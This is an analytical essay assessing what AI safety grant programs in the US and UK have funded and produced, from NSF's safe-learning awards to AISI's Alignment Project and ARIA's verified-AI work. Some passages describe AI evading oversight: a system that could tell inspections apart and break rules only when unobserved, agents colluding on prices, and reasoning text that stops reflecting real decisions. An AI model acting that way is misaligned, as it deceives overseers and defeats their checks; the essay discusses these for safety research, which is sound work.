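The team promised a formal language for requirements that extend over time, such as "after the car detects a pedestrian, it stays at least a meter away until it has passed." By February 2025, 14 months after Augusta's part of the project began, Dung Hoang Tran of Nebraska was presenting this language as a way to verify learning-enabled systems.

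The team also planned to test its methods on small self-driving cars, according to a copy of the abstract on FindGrants, a commercial grants website. These tests matter because a calculated probability can be wrong. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the Pennsylvania meeting, warns that probabilistic guarantees depend on assumptions about a system's inputs that may not hold in practice. For example, a figure of 99.9% calculated for dry roads would not apply on ice.

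Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, who lead the Pennsylvania and Berkeley project, planned to train robots in varied environments and work out how much data the training needs. Matni's talk at the meeting was titled "Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Controlling an Unknown System." Domain randomization means training a system in many randomly varied simulations. For example, a team that doesn't know how slippery a floor will be can vary the friction so the robot learns to cope with a range of floors. According to the talk's title, this method needs little data about the real system.

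That would make training cheaper, but a method can use data efficiently and still produce an unsafe robot. The project's planned demonstration, in which a four-legged robot will carry out a search-and-rescue task in unpredictable terrain and weather, is a better test of safety. The team will use anything unexpected that happens to improve the next design. Matni told Mallon that he was "okay with losing a few robots." Accepting such losses is reasonable for a machine that searches rubble alone, but it would be hard to justify for a car with passengers.

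Harvard's project is about mathematical guarantees for generative AI. Its speaker, Hanlin Zhang, gave a talk called "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking." A watermark is a hidden pattern in text or images that lets software recognize them as AI output. A strong watermark would survive any attack that preserves the output's quality.

If strong watermarks are impossible, governments shouldn't rely on watermarks alone to catch deliberate fraud. Weaker watermarks could still identify output from people who don't try to remove them. A negative result can also keep other researchers from pursuing a method that can't work, although its assumptions determine which methods it rules out. The topic is close to what NSF's call excluded, because someone who removes a watermark is an adversary.

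### What an acknowledgment shows

A talk at the meeting doesn't prove that SLES paid for the work. A paper that names the award is better evidence. One such paper is by Andreas Malikopoulos of Cornell and Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech.

Their project combines two ways for a machine to learn control. A model-based learner works out how the machine responds, such as how sharply a car turns when the wheel moves, and uses this to choose actions. A model-free learner learns by trial and error which actions work. The model-based learner usually needs less data, but it can fail if its model is wrong. According to the project's slides, the team plans a monitor for unsafe behavior and a learning method guaranteed to settle within a time fixed in advance. It will test both with robotic cars in a scale model of a city, and it also has a virtual-reality driving simulator.

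NSF's public repository links Georgia Tech's part of the award to a six-page conference paper, *Synthesis of Interacting Model-Based and Model-Free Controllers for Optimal Control*. The repository scheduled the full text for release on 8 July 2026. NSF has generally let publishers restrict access for 12 months, so the paper probably appeared in July 2025, nine months after the award started. Researchers usually submit conference papers months in advance, so the team may have done much of the work before the funding began.

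The repository credits three other NSF awards for the same paper. One is Vamvoudakis's project on adversarial learning, according to a poster list on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study cyber-physical systems (physical systems controlled by software, such as cars and power grids). The first two digits of an NSF award number normally give the fiscal year of the proposal. These three numbers begin with 18 or 22, so the awards predate the SLES program.

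If each of the four projects reported the paper in full, the combined total would count it four times. Giving each award a quarter of the credit would correct the total, but the split would be arbitrary. The SLES money might have paid for the student who had the main idea, or only for a trip to the conference.

An acknowledgment shows only that the researchers named the award as a source of support, not how much it contributed or whether they would have done the work anyway. A missing acknowledgment also proves little, because researchers can forget to name a grant or mistype its number.

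An evaluator could still find most of the program's papers through their acknowledgments. NSF's archived program page links to the program's award records, and NSF told applicants in the call to begin their proposal titles with "SLES." The evaluator could then search for each award number in NSF's repository and in the text of published papers and preprints.

Counting award numbers would overstate the number of projects, because partners in a joint project can have separate numbers, as Cornell (2415478) and Georgia Tech (2415479) do. An award's number can also change. FindGrants lists the Nebraska–Augusta project under a number beginning with 26, although the work started in 2023. NSF probably reissued the award, as it can when a researcher changes university. If so, the award survived the grant terminations of 2025, but a search for its original number would miss papers that cite the new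 one.

*High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) describes the Utah project, which studies systems that learn their goals from people. The project aims to calculate limits on how well or badly such a system will perform, develop quick tests of whether its goals match what people want, and train systems that cope with uncertainty about those goals. The evaluator should compare each paper with the group's earlier work.

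In 2021, two years before SLES opened, Brown published a paper on checking this kind of match. His slides also include a paper on how a robot can judge whether a person has shown it enough examples, which was a finalist for a prize at a conference in March 2024. That was two months after the second-round deadline, so the SLES award almost certainly didn't pay for it. The grant may still let Brown extend his methods to new kinds of human feedback, but his earlier papers aren't evidence that it has.

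### Whether NSF paid for established research

Brown's case supports a wider criticism that NSF renamed research already under way. According to *Science of Safe AI*, most SLES researchers come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, the use of mathematics to check that a system meets its requirements.

Some grantees already had NSF money for similar subjects. The poster list on CPS-VO shows older awards for Malikopoulos, Vamvoudakis, Madhur Behl of Virginia and Weiming Xiang of Augusta. It also includes a Northeastern University project called "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems," whose award number dates from fiscal 2020, well before NSF chose a nearly identical name for SLES. At least one team also built on an existing relationship. Tucker reported that the South Carolina partner in Naira Hovakimyan's Illinois project had been a postdoctoral researcher in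 Hovakimyan's laboratory.

*Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists SLES alongside NSF's programs on cyber-physical systems and secure computing as federal support for related research. Researchers in the area therefore had other places to apply, though this doesn't prove that the programs duplicated each other.

An older award also doesn't prove that SLES paid for the same work twice. A researcher could reasonably need both of Behl's grants. The earlier one was for safe and agile autonomous systems, and he is using the SLES money to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios in which driving software fails, so that engineers can fix it.

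NSF could also reply that high-confidence safety requires expertise in control engineering. Control engineers have long defined a set of safe states, such as all the positions in which a drone is clear of the ceiling, and proved that the system stays within it. NSF requested a similarly precise guarantee in its call for proposals, and few other fields had experience providing one. Hovakimyan's team is building on Simplex, an older design with the same kind of trusted fallback that DARPA's teams used on their taxiing aircraft.

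Matni said people were already using versions of his approach "ad hoc all over the place." He wants to turn them into a standard procedure that doesn't require special skill. Such a procedure would help every developer, so developing it is a good use of public money.

This defense is weaker for generative AI because, as *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges, safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots. The report also criticizes many robustness methods for assuming narrow and artificial threats. For example, computer vision researchers often test small mathematical changes to an image, while a real camera has to deal with rain or fog.

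The Illinois project on graph neural networks raises a different doubt. These networks learn from connections, such as payments between bank accounts. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) defines safety as "performance assurance against hazards," meaning that a network should keep working well when something disturbs it or its data change. A fraud detector that stays accurate as criminals change their habits would meet this definition. But the definition doesn't cover harm from a network that works as intended. It is also close to the ordinary aim of making a model accurate on new data.

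There is less evidence that the program drew academics into AI safety, which is another defense of it. NSF wanted to create a community of researchers, and *Science of Safe AI* names about 80 participants in the one-day workshop. But the organizers invited many of the outsiders for their existing work on machine-learning theory or language models, and attending a workshop doesn't show that someone has changed fields.

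The meeting broadened the discussion. One of its four working groups dealt with attacks on language models and AI agents, although NSF's call had excluded security research. A poster by Alexander Robey covered ways to trick robots controlled by language models, a subject that requires expertise in both fields. The number of SLES researchers who published their first safety paper after winning an award, and the number of their students who stayed in the field, would be better evidence of recruitment.

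*Science of Safe AI* mostly sets out questions for future work. The researchers met partly to discuss their results, but the report doesn't evaluate the program or assess individual awards. It also argues that governments should fund academic safety research, which would benefit the people making the argument.

NSF said it would consider the program a success if developers of future systems could explain, with rigorous evidence, why those systems are safe in unpredictable environments. Papers alone can't meet that standard, so NSF could ask each team to name in its final report any developer who has used the team's method, the system involved and the safety claim the method supported.

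## What the British grants have produced so far

Only the Systemic Safety Grants are old enough to have final results. AISI published its list of 20 winners by April 2025 and expected findings over the following 12 months, so the teams should have finished by spring 2026 unless they received extensions. The Alignment Project's first grants date from February 2026, so two-year projects are still in their first year. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program runs until the end of 2027.

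### The 20 systemic projects

UK AISI sorted the projects into seven themes. The table groups them slightly differently, by subject, and names the leading institutions.

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI agents and how they interact | Oxford (agents that operate computers); Edinburgh (competitive and cooperative games); King's College London (cooperation in groups of agents); Leeds (telecom networks) |
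| Health, law and finance | Newton's Tree (language models in clinics); Ulster (judicial decisions); Edinburgh (investment strategies) |
| Transport and hazardous industry | Coventry (synthetic data for driverless vehicles); Health and Safety Executive with Emlyn Square (high-hazard sites) |
| Work and public services | Cambridge with Anglia Ruskin (public sector); King's College London with two robotics firms (workforce skills); Queen Mary (workplaces) |
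| False information | Alan Turing Institute (disinformation during security incidents); Oxford with McGill and Mila (checking content) |
| Privacy and confidential computing | Imperial (private use of AI models); Glasgow with Edinburgh (smart wearables); Southampton with partners in London and Queensland (locating people from photographs) |
| Accountability and decisions | Nottingham (learning from incidents); East Anglia with Sussex (resilience and accountability); Oxford (hard choices) |

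The projects on games and groups of agents examine whether agents can start to compete or collude when no designer intended it. Suppose two shops let AI agents set their prices. Each agent learns that the other responds to every price cut with its own, and without being told to cooperate, both settle at £12 for an item that would cost £10 in a competitive market. A team can produce this result fairly easily in a simple game, but it would matter more to a regulator if it appeared in a realistic market or in a telecom network, the setting of the Leeds project.

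The Southampton project is about AI models that can use details such as road markings and roofs to work out where a photograph was taken. The team is assessing this risk to privacy and looking for ways to reduce it. If a model could place 60% of holiday photographs within a kilometer, and a small edit to the image cut that to 10%, the edit would clearly protect people from that model. The team would also need to test the edit on later models, since people can't take back photographs they have already posted.

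The project on high-hazard sites has the shortest route to practical use because one of its two leaders is the research center of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The regulator could put a finding about AI in chemical plants, for example, directly into its guidance. Evidence of use would be new guidance or a changed inspection that cites the project, not the regulator's participation alone.

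One Oxford project shows that AISI applied its rule about scope loosely. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are studying choices in which two options are "on a par", where neither is better but they aren't equally good. For example, a patient might be unable to decide between a treatment that would lengthen her life and one that would make it more comfortable. If the two were exactly equal, making one slightly cheaper would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. A machine that gives every option a single score will nearly always rank one above the others, and may hide the difficulty from the patient.

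A better machine would recognize such cases and ask her about them, but to be useful it would also have to avoid asking about easy ones. UK AISI describes this work as exploring "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory", which sounds like a change to the AI system itself, whereas the call was supposed to fund protection for the institutions around AI.

The scheme as a whole appears to have no public final report. Individual teams may well have published papers, but anyone judging the scheme has to collect them from more than a dozen universities, companies and public bodies. If AISI asked these 20 teams for final reports, as it does in the Alignment Project, it could publish a page on each project with the research question, the main finding and any organization that has acted on that finding.

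AISI set the scheme three objectives: to understand systemic risks, to develop frameworks that keep AI safe at scale, and to bring together people from different disciplines. The list of winners is already some evidence of progress on the third, because it includes a judicial technology center, an industrial regulator and a philosopher. Progress on the first two depends on the research findings.

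### The Challenge Fund

Much less is known about the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025. AISI has not published how many projects it funded, who received the money or what they found, and no public result credits the fund. At the launch, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. For early applicants, that deadline passed in mid-2025, whether counted from the launch or from their applications.

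The UK AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, from about June 2025, reported over a hundred applications in the first three months but no winners. AISI was still changing the terms at that point. It had planned to pay teams only when they completed their projects, but switched to monthly payments after applicants complained about cash flow. These changes may explain some of the delay.

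AISI could publish the number of Challenge Fund awards, the total paid and the broad topics without helping an attacker, even if some projects on misuse or cyberattacks are too sensitive to describe in detail. Without this information, an evaluator can't tell whether the fund has supported good work or has barely spent its £5 million.

AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's programs for outside researchers had "attracted thousands of proposals" (Beaumont, 2025). The number of proposals measures demand for funding. The review says much more about AISI's own research, including tests of more than 30 advanced models and a study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants. Those results came from AISI's research program and shouldn't count as results of its grants.

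### Scientist AI

AISI chose three of the 60 Alignment Project grants to illustrate the fund's range. The best known is Scientist AI, an AI system that Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing to be safe by design.

According to AISI, part of the system keeps track of where each piece of web text came from and how far to trust it. An ordinary language model learns from a forum post claiming that a diet cures diabetes in much the same way as it learns from a medical textbook. LawZero wants its model to learn instead that someone on a forum made the claim, which is true even if the diet doesn't work. The model should then be better at separating fact from opinion and less likely to pick up bad habits from online conversation.

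Scientist AI also divides reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own, and without such goals it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

The checker has to be very accurate, because most hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the first component proposes 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and the checker correctly judges 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. It will accept nine true hypotheses and nine false ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong. If it rejected 99% of the false ones, it would accept only about one of them. LawZero should therefore report how many accepted hypotheses turn out to be false, and whether that number rises when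 the first component gets better at making false hypotheses sound convincing.

The readable conversation needs its own test, because two components trained together could come to use ordinary words in unusual ways, and people would then read an argument that doesn't explain the decision. Researchers could change one step in a message and see whether the checker's verdict changes as it should. If they reverse a crucial step and the verdict stays the same, the text isn't the real reasoning.

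Even a system that passed these tests might be less capable than ordinary models, and companies might not use it. It could still help as an independent check on another company's model. On the day it announced the award, before the grant had produced any results, AISI wrote that the project "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems".

### Rules, incentives and memory

Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying two branches of economics, mechanism design and information design, to AI. In mechanism design, economists choose the rules of a game so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good outcome. For example, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. In information design, economists keep the rules fixed and choose what each participant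 knows.

The team is modeling how an AI system's behavior adapts to its user's preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. It is also studying memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget, which an employer can't do to an employee. If a shopping assistant remembers that a customer once paid £900 for a flight, it could use this to find her a better seat. But if the airline runs the assistant, the same memory could help the airline charge her £900 again. Deleting the memory removes both the benefit and the risk, and the team could work out when deletion is worthwhile.

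Forgetting might also make inspections more effective. Suppose a system gains one point when it breaks a rule unnoticed and loses 20 points when an inspector catches it. If it can't remember earlier cases or tell an inspection from ordinary use, it faces the same odds every time. If a share p of cases are inspections, and inspections always catch violations, then breaking the rule gains the system an average of (1 − p) − 20p points, which is negative once p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the system could recognize inspections, it could follow the rule only during them, and no number of inspections would deter it from breaking the rule the rest of the time.

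This calculation assumes that the system adds up gains and losses as an economist would. Real language models may not, and nobody knows what point values a trained model acts on, if any. The project would therefore need to make a prediction about actual models, for example that erasing a certain kind of memory reduces rule-breaking by a stated amount, and have someone test it. Theorems alone would be a respectable result in economics but would give a developer little to use.

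### A more predictable way to train

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. Training is often compared to a ball rolling through hilly country, where height represents error. Most optimizers act as if there were friction, so the ball settles in a valley that is hard to predict. In Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, the ball doesn't lose energy to friction. AISI says the method's behavior follows a known probability distribution, so researchers could calculate in advance how likely training is to end in each region.

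To make training safer, the researchers would have to improve its outcome as well as predict it. For example, the formula might give a 99% chance that training ends in a simple solution that only appears aligned, rather than a more complex one that really is. That warning would be useful, but the researchers would still have to change the odds. AISI says the team will examine whether the method can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions. This work matters most for safety. It is also the most uncertain, because the researchers must be able to tell which solutions are aligned.

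The project's title also mentions symmetry breaking. A transformer's attention blocks determine which words are relevant to one another by comparing two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. Rotating both by the same amount doesn't change the result, so many different parameter settings give exactly the same model. The change the team plans to test in these blocks presumably removes some of this redundancy. The team hopes this will make training faster and produce better models.

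The team has promised a test "at meaningful scale", which is expensive for a claim about probabilities because it takes many training runs. If the formula predicts that 20% of runs will end in a certain solution, ten runs should produce about two. But even if the prediction were right, ten runs would produce four or more about 12% of the time, so they could hardly distinguish 20% from 40%. A hundred runs would be enough, but few universities could afford to train a large model that many times. The team will probably have to test the probabilities on small models and use a few large runs to check that the method trains as well as standard optimizers.

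Two other grants at Stanford concern the causes of misalignment. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's project to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Such a model would be most useful if it identified warning signs that developers can measure before training ends. Showing only that misalignment is possible would add little, because most people in the field already accept this.

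John Duchi leads the other project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari. It is about what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. A person who rates answers may choose the one that flatters her, although she would prefer an accurate one if she thought about it. More ratings of the same kind would only measure that bias more precisely. The project could show which additional questions, and how many, would reveal what she really wants.

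### An early paper from the Alignment Project

One paper that credits the Alignment Project, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, appeared in September 2026, seven months after AISI announced the grants. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, and later tune it to behave well. Midtraining comes between these two stages. In alignment midtraining, developers use it to teach the model about how an AI system should behave, hoping that the later tuning will carry over to more situations.

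A fair test of this idea needs two copies of a model that differ only in the middle stage. If, in unfamiliar situations, the ordinary copy behaved badly 20% of the time and the midtrained copy 5%, the extra stage would seem to help. But companies continue to train their models for tasks such as coding, so researchers should also check whether the difference survives that training. If both copies then behaved badly 20% of the time, the benefit would be too fragile to rely on.

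The paper cites company research that appeared after the grants were announced, including a post on alignment midtraining that OpenAI published in March 2026 and a related one that Anthropic published in May. Both companies also support the Alignment Project, so outside researchers are examining a technique that the fund's own backers are interested in. An independent grant program should make this kind of work possible.

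The acknowledgment also names Coefficient Giving and doesn't divide the credit, so it's unclear, as with NSF's papers, whether the work would have happened without the government grant. The researchers used AI, under their supervision, to help design and run the experiments and to generate some of the data. This may explain how they finished so quickly, and it makes independent replication more valuable.

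### How Safeguarded AI is supposed to work

A water tank shows how the pieces fit together. The world model is that between 0 and 2 cm of water flows into the tank each minute, and opening a drain removes 3 cm a minute. The specification is that the level must never rise above 100 cm. A neural network decides when to open the drain, for reasons nobody understands.

Suppose the certificate shows that the network always opens the drain when the level is above 97 cm. If the level is at or below 97 cm, it can reach at most 99 cm a minute later. If it is between 97 and 99 cm, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 1 cm. So if the level starts below 97 cm, it will never go above 99 cm. The checker only has to confirm what the network does above 97 cm and how the level can change in one minute, and the conclusion holds for as long as the tank operates.

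Many real systems have no absolute limits. If a rare storm could bring any amount of water, the specification has to limit the probability of an overflow instead. The AI can then look for a risk score that depends on the state of the tank and has three properties:

- The score is never negative.
- The score is at least 1 whenever the tank overflows.
- On average, the score never rises from one minute to the next.

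If the score starts at 0.001, the probability that the tank ever overflows is at most 0.1%. A higher probability would push the average score above 0.001, which the last property rules out. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham leads a project, listed by ARIA, to extend these certificates to requirements about order and timing, such as "after every alarm, the valve closes within a minute."

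Finding the right score can be extremely hard, but checking it is much easier. ARIA therefore plans to have AI search for the score, for example by training a neural network to represent it, and to keep the checker simple. This would also guard against the kind of incorrect answers that tools gave in the neural network verification competition. A sound checker would reject any false proof from a mistaken or dishonest AI, although the AI could still waste time.

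People would still have to choose the specification. ARIA suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. Suppose a power grid has a 2% chance of a major blackout each winter, and an AI controller would cut this to 1%. An absolute limit of 0.5% would forbid the controller and leave people with the 2% risk. A relative limit would allow it, but only if the world model also correctly describes what would happen without the controller.

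The greatest difficulty is the world model. If a burst pipe sends 5 cm a minute into the tank, the tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. ARIA's approach is to build cautious models that include every behavior the real system might show, and to monitor the system for observations that don't fit. But if a model allows for everything, it may be impossible to prove any controller safe. No controller could guarantee safety against an inflow of 5 cm a minute, because the drain removes only 3 cm.

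This problem is smaller for software, since the code that a proof describes is also the code that runs. That is one reason cybersecurity is a sensible place for ARIA to begin after its change of course. ARIA also points to HACMS, an earlier DARPA program whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence for the general approach, but ARIA has to show that AI can reduce the work of producing such proofs enough to make them practical for much larger systems.

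### ARIA's tools, papers and demonstrations

The theory teams are designing a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. Engineers describe a chemical process, a computer network and a random event in different mathematical languages, which makes it hard to prove anything about a system that contains all three. ARIA expects a single, dissertation-length definition of the common language. Its highest ambition is a theory comparable to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for most business databases.

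Other teams are building a database for AI agents that work on proofs. Many agents could explore different routes at once, and the database could reject new entries that lack a valid proof. Other work covers tools that help people find gaps in a specification and ways to decide whose preferences it should reflect. An overlooked assumption will matter more as AI takes over routine proofs, because people will have less reason to look at the details.

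ARIA's May 2026 plan describes what the toolkit should do but does not report a finished version. It lists a relevant April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory projects in the program. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* covers stability certificates for systems made of several parts. In this approach, each part has a guarantee that holds as long as the guarantees for neighboring parts hold. Engineers could then certify a large grid piece by piece instead of checking every combination of events at once.

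Other papers on ARIA's list are weaker evidence of what the program has achieved. In 2021, three years before the program began, Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate, who leads a project at Oxford, published a method for training neural networks to act as stability certificates. Giacobbe's *Neural Model Checking* appeared at a conference in late 2024, within months of the program's start. These papers explain why ARIA chose the researchers, but ARIA can't have funded the 2021 paper and probably funded little of the work on the 2024 one.

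The application teams should provide the most persuasive results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, had won funding to develop methods that give AI systems numerical safety guarantees. The nine teams won this money before ARIA turned towards cybersecurity. A good demonstration would compare the AI-assisted method with an existing one on the same system, and report the hours of expert work, the share of the system that the proof covers and any failures that occurred despite the proof.

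ARIA has promised to make the work on tools open-source, or to license it on similarly permissive terms, by default, so outsiders should be able to test the language, the database and the checker. ARIA has made no such promise for the applications, because some will contain sensitive or commercially valuable material. A company might then advertise a "verified" product without showing anyone the specification. ARIA could require each application team to publish at least the specification and the main assumptions, since buyers can't judge a proof's value without knowing what it covers.
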